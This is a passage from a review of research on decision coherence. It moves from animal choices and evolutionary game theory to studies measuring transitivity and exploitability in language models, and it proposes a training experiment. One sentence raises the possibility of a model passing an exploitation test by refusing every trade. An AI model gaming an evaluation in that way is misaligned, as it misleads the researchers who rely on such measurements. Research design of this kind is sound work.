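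A trait that protects the lineage but lowers each copy's chance of success can look like the result of selection between groups. *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* derives such behaviour from a similar model in which selection acts only on individuals.

Copies of a language model would share this kind of risk if a single incident led a developer to withdraw them all, but much less of it if each customer decided separately whether to keep using the model. Ordinary reinforcement learning averages rewards over many games and doesn't delete the model after one failure, so it should favour always taking the action with the higher average reward. Brennan and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether real language models match probabilities as their theory predicts.

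### Circular choices that get more food

*Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) reports that an animal that gains food at the highest possible rate can still have circular preferences. The best policy can be to choose B over A, C over B and A over C, according to Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014). According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, the result requires that the foods available now help predict which foods will be available soon, and that at least one food takes a different amount of time to handle from the others.

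A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose an animal comes across two foods every ten minutes. It can eat only one at a time, and a food disappears if the animal doesn't start eating it soon enough.

| Food | Energy | Time to eat | Disappears after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| B | 6 | 5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| C | 3 | 2 minutes | 1 minute |

If the animal is offered A and B, it can eat only one before the other disappears, so it takes B, which has more energy. If it is offered B and C, it should start with C, because B will still be there two minutes later and the two together provide 9 units of energy. If it is offered A and C, it can eat only one, so it takes A. It therefore picks B over A, C over B, and A over C, which is a cycle, even though each choice gets it as much energy as possible.

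If all three foods are available, the animal should again eat C and then B. It therefore starts with C when B is available but rejects C when the only alternative is A. This violates another common principle of rational choice, that removing an option an agent didn't choose shouldn't change its choice. Nature News reports that researchers have seen honeybees, grey jays and hummingbirds violate this principle.

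The economist Herbert Gintis told Nature News that such results aren't anomalous, because the animal has more than three options. In the example, it chooses among plans that can be ranked consistently: C followed by B is worth 9, B alone 6, A alone 4 and C alone 3. An animal that understood its situation would also be safe from a money pump. It would not trade B for C if B then disappeared, because it would be giving up 6 for 3.

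An animal can also appear inconsistent because its state changes. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* explains that an option's value depends on both the option and the state of the animal choosing it. A bird that prefers water when thirsty and seeds when hungry might trade one for the other and later trade back without making a mistake. According to the University of Bristol, earlier explanations of circular choice relied on such changes of state, but the 2014 result doesn't need them.

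Evolved animals may follow rules that worked in their usual surroundings without calculating the best plan. Houston, McNamara and Steer point out in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* that several rules can do well where they evolved but perform very differently in a new environment such as a laboratory. Suppose our animal evolved to take C whenever it sees B and C together. This rule was harmless in its usual surroundings, but if an experimenter removes the rejected food immediately, the animal gets 3 each time when it could have had 6.

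Experiments with starlings suggest that selection can keep fixed rules and inconsistent choices. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) offered the birds options that delivered food with different probabilities after a delay. The birds came to prefer an option with a lower chance of food when they learned the outcome right after choosing it. They could do nothing with this information, so they got less food because of the preference. They had no such preference when the information came just before the outcome.

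In the wild, early information could save a bird time. Suppose finding prey takes 1 second and chasing it takes 10. One kind of prey gets away half the time, but the bird finds out only at the end. The other kind gets away 80 per cent of the time, but the bird can tell at once when it will and give up. A bird that chases only the first kind makes a catch every 22 seconds on average, while one that chases only the second makes a catch every 15. If the bird couldn't give up early, as in the experiment, it would catch the second kind only every 55 seconds. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that the starlings' preference would maximize their gains if they could use the information.

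Some circular preferences have no such explanation. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that tiny worms choosing between smells at particular doses prefer trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The researchers trace the inconsistency to interactions within single sensory neurons. It may be a side effect of how the worm's senses work that has never harmed the worm enough for selection to remove it. The researchers had to adjust the doses to get a reliable circle, so such circles may be rare in the worm's normal life.

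The same species chooses more consistently between foods. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* finds that the worms choose as if maximizing a utility function, even when both the type and amount of food vary. This is a stricter test than comparing options in pairs, which can't show whether an animal prefers more of a good thing to less. The paper also lists primates, birds, fish, bees and slime moulds that choose between pairs without circular preferences. In one experiment, male fruit flies' choices among females from ten inbred strains fitted a single ranking. Random choices in each of the 45 pairs would produce such a ranking about once in ten million times.

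These findings fit the idea that selection produces consistent choices mainly where inconsistency reduces fitness, although the two worm experiments used different tests and kinds of options.

### Preferring to randomize

In the model of Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, some games have no stable outcome because agents that maximize expected utility never strictly prefer to randomize. *Evolution of Non-Expected Utility Preferences* (von Widekind, 2005) drops the independence axiom and proves that every symmetric two-player, two-action game then has at least one stable outcome.

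In this model, types have preferences over pairs of mixed strategies, which specify how likely each player is to take each action. The preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and must satisfy a technical condition on mixtures that ensures any two types have an equilibrium to play. Players still see each other's preferences, and fitness still comes from the base game.

The earlier prisoner's dilemma in which a player gets 8 for defecting on a cooperator shows why dropping independence helps. In its efficient outcome, each player cooperates with probability 3/4 and earns 3.25. But expected utility maximizers that played this way were indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so entrants could exploit them.

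Now suppose that residents want to cooperate exactly as often as their partner. If x is a resident's probability of cooperating and y is its partner's, the resident's utility can be

$$V(x,y) = -(x-y)^2$$

Against a partner that cooperates with probability 3/4, the resident strictly prefers to do the same. It assigns this a utility of 0, compared with −0.0625 for cooperating every time and −0.5625 for defecting every time. An entrant that cooperates with any probability y meets residents that also cooperate with probability y, so it earns

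$$1 + 6y - 4y^2$$

This payoff is highest at y = 3/4, where it equals the residents' 3.25. An entrant that always defects earns 1, and one that always cooperates earns 3. Entrants also can't earn more than 3.25 against one another, because that is the most two players can each get by acting alike. A small group of entrants therefore never earns more than the residents, so the outcome is stable. The same argument works in games with more than two actions.

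von Widekind proves that, even with this larger set of preferences, a stable outcome must still be efficient. The result is different when preferences can depend on who the opponent is. Herold and Kuzmics allowed that and found so many stable outcomes, including inefficient ones, that an earlier version of their paper had the subtitle "Almost anything is stable". Von Widekind's residents respond only to what their partner does, so they can't single out newcomers for punishment to protect a bad arrangement.

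Expected utility maximizers can also sustain full cooperation when it is the efficient outcome, as in the original prisoner's dilemma with a payoff of 5, so the theorem doesn't show that selection generally favors agents that violate independence. The theorem also concerns resistance to invasion, so it doesn't show that a population starting elsewhere would reach a stable outcome. Finally, it requires visible preferences, because a resident's unusual preference would bring it no advantage if opponents couldn't see that the resident would match them.

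Selection might still favour unusual attitudes to chance when preferences aren't visible. The simulations in *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making* suggest that risky preferences can become competitive as selection grows stronger. The simulated agents could differ both in their liking for risk and in their tendency to treat small probabilities as larger than they are. Only the tendency to inflate small probabilities violates independence, since a utility function can produce a liking for risk by giving large prizes extra weight.

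In von Widekind's model, the agent's preferences really do violate the independence axiom. Counting the opponent's response explains why the violation raises fitness, but doesn't remove it. The violation could also cause trouble outside the game. Suppose the resident draws a random number to decide whether to cooperate. If the result is to defect, it would rather draw again than defect for certain. If the result is to cooperate, it would also rather draw again. An agent that applied these preferences after each draw might keep paying to draw again and never act. It would avoid this problem if it had to commit to its probabilities before the draw, for example by submitting a program that draws once and carries out the result.

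## Are trained models becoming more coherent, and is competition the cause?

Theory has not settled how far competition pushes agents towards consistent choices, but researchers have begun to measure how consistent language models are. Larger models give more consistent answers to survey questions. However, recent models still give contradictory answers when the same question is put in a different form, and their mistakes on long tasks are often erratic.

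### Choosing between pairs of outcomes

The main evidence that coherence grows with size comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. They asked each question several times and in both orders. They then assumed that the value a model puts on each outcome varies around an average, following a normal distribution. The chance that the model picks x over y is then

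$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{s}\right)$$

Here d is the average value of x minus the average value of y, s² is the sum of the two values' variances, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns d/s into a probability. If the formula fits the model's choices, one ranking explains them, apart from random variation.

The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent that random answers would produce. Larger models also valued a lottery closer to the average value of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires. But these models were of the GPT-4o generation, and when they answered freely, for example by naming the one painting they would save from a museum fire, even the largest picked the option with the highest fitted utility only a little over 60 per cent of the time.

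Some models answered "A" to a question whichever outcome came first. Mazeika and colleagues count this as indifference, because averaging the two orders gives a 50–50 split and the averaged data fit the formula much better. But a habit of picking the first option could also hide a weak preference, and a user who asks only once gets an answer that may depend on the order. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that twelve models ranked investments almost perfectly transitively, but the value a model attached to an option could change if the option moved within the list or if a plainly worse third option was added. When two investments were nearly equal, these shifts could change which one the model chose.

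*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) applied a stricter test to seven open models. Suppose a model picks A over B 84 per cent of the time and B over C 60 per cent. If it has one ranking and its choices are equally noisy throughout, it should pick A over C at least 84 per cent of the time. Every model broke this rule by more than chance on all four tasks, even with the wording and order fixed.

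That result alone doesn't refute the formula in *Utility Engineering*, which lets the values of some outcomes vary more than others. If A, B and C have average values of 2, 1 and 0, and C's value varies far more than the others, the formula can give an 84 per cent chance of choosing A over B, 60 per cent for B over C and only 69 per cent for A over C. An outright cycle is harder to explain with the formula. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

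Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and draws on a different one each time, much as a committee of consistent voters can produce a cycle. They estimate that one ranking was enough in only 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Explaining OLMo 3 7B's answers about which American city has more people took almost five rankings. Because that question has a correct answer, the extra rankings probably reflect confused knowledge rather than competing values.

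### Asking for the same value in two ways

A model can rank options consistently and still give inconsistent answers about how much better one is than another. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked for that person's valuations in dollars. Suppose a model answers that the person would pay up to $500 for one hotel room and $420 for another. If both rooms cost $300, an $80 discount on the second should make the person indifferent between them. Ford and colleagues asked for that discount separately and checked whether a single set of values could explain all the answers.

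No single set of values could do so for any of the six models. With the best-fitting values, the typical error was 2 to 6 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. In 1 to 6 of 48 comparisons, each model clearly favoured opposite options depending on which of the two ways it was asked. The study has no human comparison, and people's stated valuations also depend on how a question is put.

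A trader can also exploit inconsistent probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the chances that a share's return would fall within various ranges, usually one range at a time. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 for the lower half of a range, 0.3833 for the upper half and 0.8167 for the whole. A trader could buy a third of a bet on each half for a total of 0.261 and sell a third of a bet on the whole for 0.272. The payouts cancel whatever the return, so the trader keeps 0.011.

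Andrews and Sarkar calculated the largest profit per unit staked that a trader could guarantee in this way. It ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Newer models were not reliably more coherent, since GPT-OSS-120B came out in August 2025 and had the lowest figure in a group that included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Irrelevant remarks, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70 per cent, made GPT-OSS-120B easier to exploit. Because 95 per cent of its answers were identical in all five repetitions, randomness was not the main reason for its contradictions. When the researchers asked about all 14 ranges in one question, the guaranteed profit almost disappeared.

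### Acting on a preference

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether a model's survey answers predict how well it works. Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to seven models' choices, as Mazeika and colleagues had done, and these utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

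Judges who couldn't see which outcome had been promised preferred the work done for the high-ranked one 51 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because work written after an explicit appeal for effort won 77 per cent of comparisons. The sponsor's offer did sometimes affect the work. When the prize was something generally harmful, the work won only about 40 per cent of comparisons with work for which no sponsor offered anything. The survey had measured a stable pattern of answers, but the models didn't detectably try harder for the outcomes they ranked higher.

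Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at mistakes instead of preferences. They ran the same model on the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal would have high bias and low variance. Incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model improves. If squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, total error drops from 10 to 2 but incoherence rises from 20 to 50 per cent.

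On science questions, software repairs and questions about safety, the longer models reasoned or acted, the more their errors came from variance. Among attempts at the same question, longer ones were also more erratic than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. Yet giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in most cases, so long reasoning may often be a sign of incoherence rather than its cause.

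Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models' mistakes were less erratic on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to fail unpredictably than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. But they believe none of their tasks meaningfully rewarded the wrong thing, and they expect systematic errors to matter more when training does reward it.

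### Why the measures disagree

Three imaginary agents show how a system can look coherent on one measure and incoherent on another.

| Agent | Cycles in a survey | Variation when a question is repeated | Reliable losses to a money pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and trades accordingly | Yes | None | Yes |
| Has one ranking but makes random slips | Few | Some | No |
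| Has the same circular preferences but never pays to get back what it sold | Yes | None | No |

By the measure in *The Hot Mess of AI*, the first agent's mistakes would be entirely systematic, although no utility function over A, B and C fits its choices. A money pump would not detect the third agent's circular preferences. A survey can't show whether any of the three agents would work towards what it prefers.

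Instructions can also change what a test measures. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) checks all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but it tells the models to maximize money when testing continuity and independence. A high score on those two tests shows that a model can apply a goal it was given, not that it has consistent preferences of its own.

Easy tests can hide inconsistency as well. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods at different prices. GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on an index where 1 means perfectly consistent, higher than people in similar experiments. Even a model this old could score well because the test, with only two goods and a limited number of budgets, offered few chances for contradiction.

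### What could have caused the trend

Survey coherence could rise with size without any competition, because models learn mainly by predicting text and larger models learn more from it. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models' utilities resemble one another, and they suspect overlapping training text is the reason. Their comparison can't establish this, because larger models differ from smaller ones in more than size.

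Later training can add inconsistencies. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. Most satisfied transitivity, and all the violations occurred in versions trained to chat or follow instructions.

Training without an opponent can also make models more consistent. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on forecast outcomes made a model's probabilities harder to exploit, although the training did not directly reward consistency. Andrews also reports that models satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms better when they reason for longer. Buchanan and Foster used ordinary fine-tuning to give an open model a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices then closely matched that attitude.

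Competition might still add to coherence, but no study appears to have compared a language model's coherence before and after multi-agent training. Competition also doesn't have to lead to a single ranking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a training method that can accommodate circular preferences, in which two policies compete to give the answers evaluators prefer.

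Suppose evaluators as a group prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. A policy that always gives A loses to one that always gives C. In the only equilibrium, both policies give each answer a third of the time, so training against a rival would reward a model for varying its answers.

### An experiment to isolate competition

To test whether competition makes a model more coherent, researchers would have to train copies of one model in ways that differ only in the opponent. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) offers a precedent. It compares five sequences of three training methods to separate their effects, which are mixed together in a model that has gone through several stages.

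A trading game could provide the setting. In each game, the model acts for a client whose wishes it knows only from a written description, and it earns points according to how well its final goods satisfy those wishes. Ford and colleagues' results suggest that its valuations would often conflict, which gives a rival something to exploit. Four copies would play equally many games for the same reward:

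| Copy | Source of the offers | What the rival earns points for |
|---|---|---|
| Trained alone | A program that makes random offers | No rival |
| Ordinary rivals | Another learning agent | Satisfying its own client |
| Exploiters | Another learning agent | Gains from trades that leave the model with the same goods but less money |
| Replayed offers | A recording of the offers that exploiters made to a different copy | No live rival |

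Exploiters present unusually difficult trades and also adapt to the model's latest weaknesses, and the copy with replayed offers helps separate the two effects. If that copy became as coherent as the one facing live exploiters, the difficult trades would be enough to explain the gain, and developers could get the same benefit from a fixed set of exercises.

The tests should use choices that the game never scored, since training on the score teaches a model how to rank the goods it covers. Researchers could ask about outcomes like those in *Utility Engineering*, ask for the dollar value of unfamiliar products in two ways, and measure how much the model's errors vary on long tasks. They should also train new exploiters against each finished copy, with the same budget for each, in a market that none of the copies had seen. The starting model must be inconsistent enough to leave room for improvement,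 so researchers can't rely on a survey where fewer than 1 per cent of triples form cycles.

A model could pass the exploitation test by refusing every trade, so the researchers would also have to count how many good offers it accepts. If the copy trained against exploiters lost less money but gave just as many circular answers in the survey, it would have learned to avoid exploitation without its preferences becoming more consistent. Each kind of training would need several runs, because results can differ under identical settings, as they did for Piche and colleagues.
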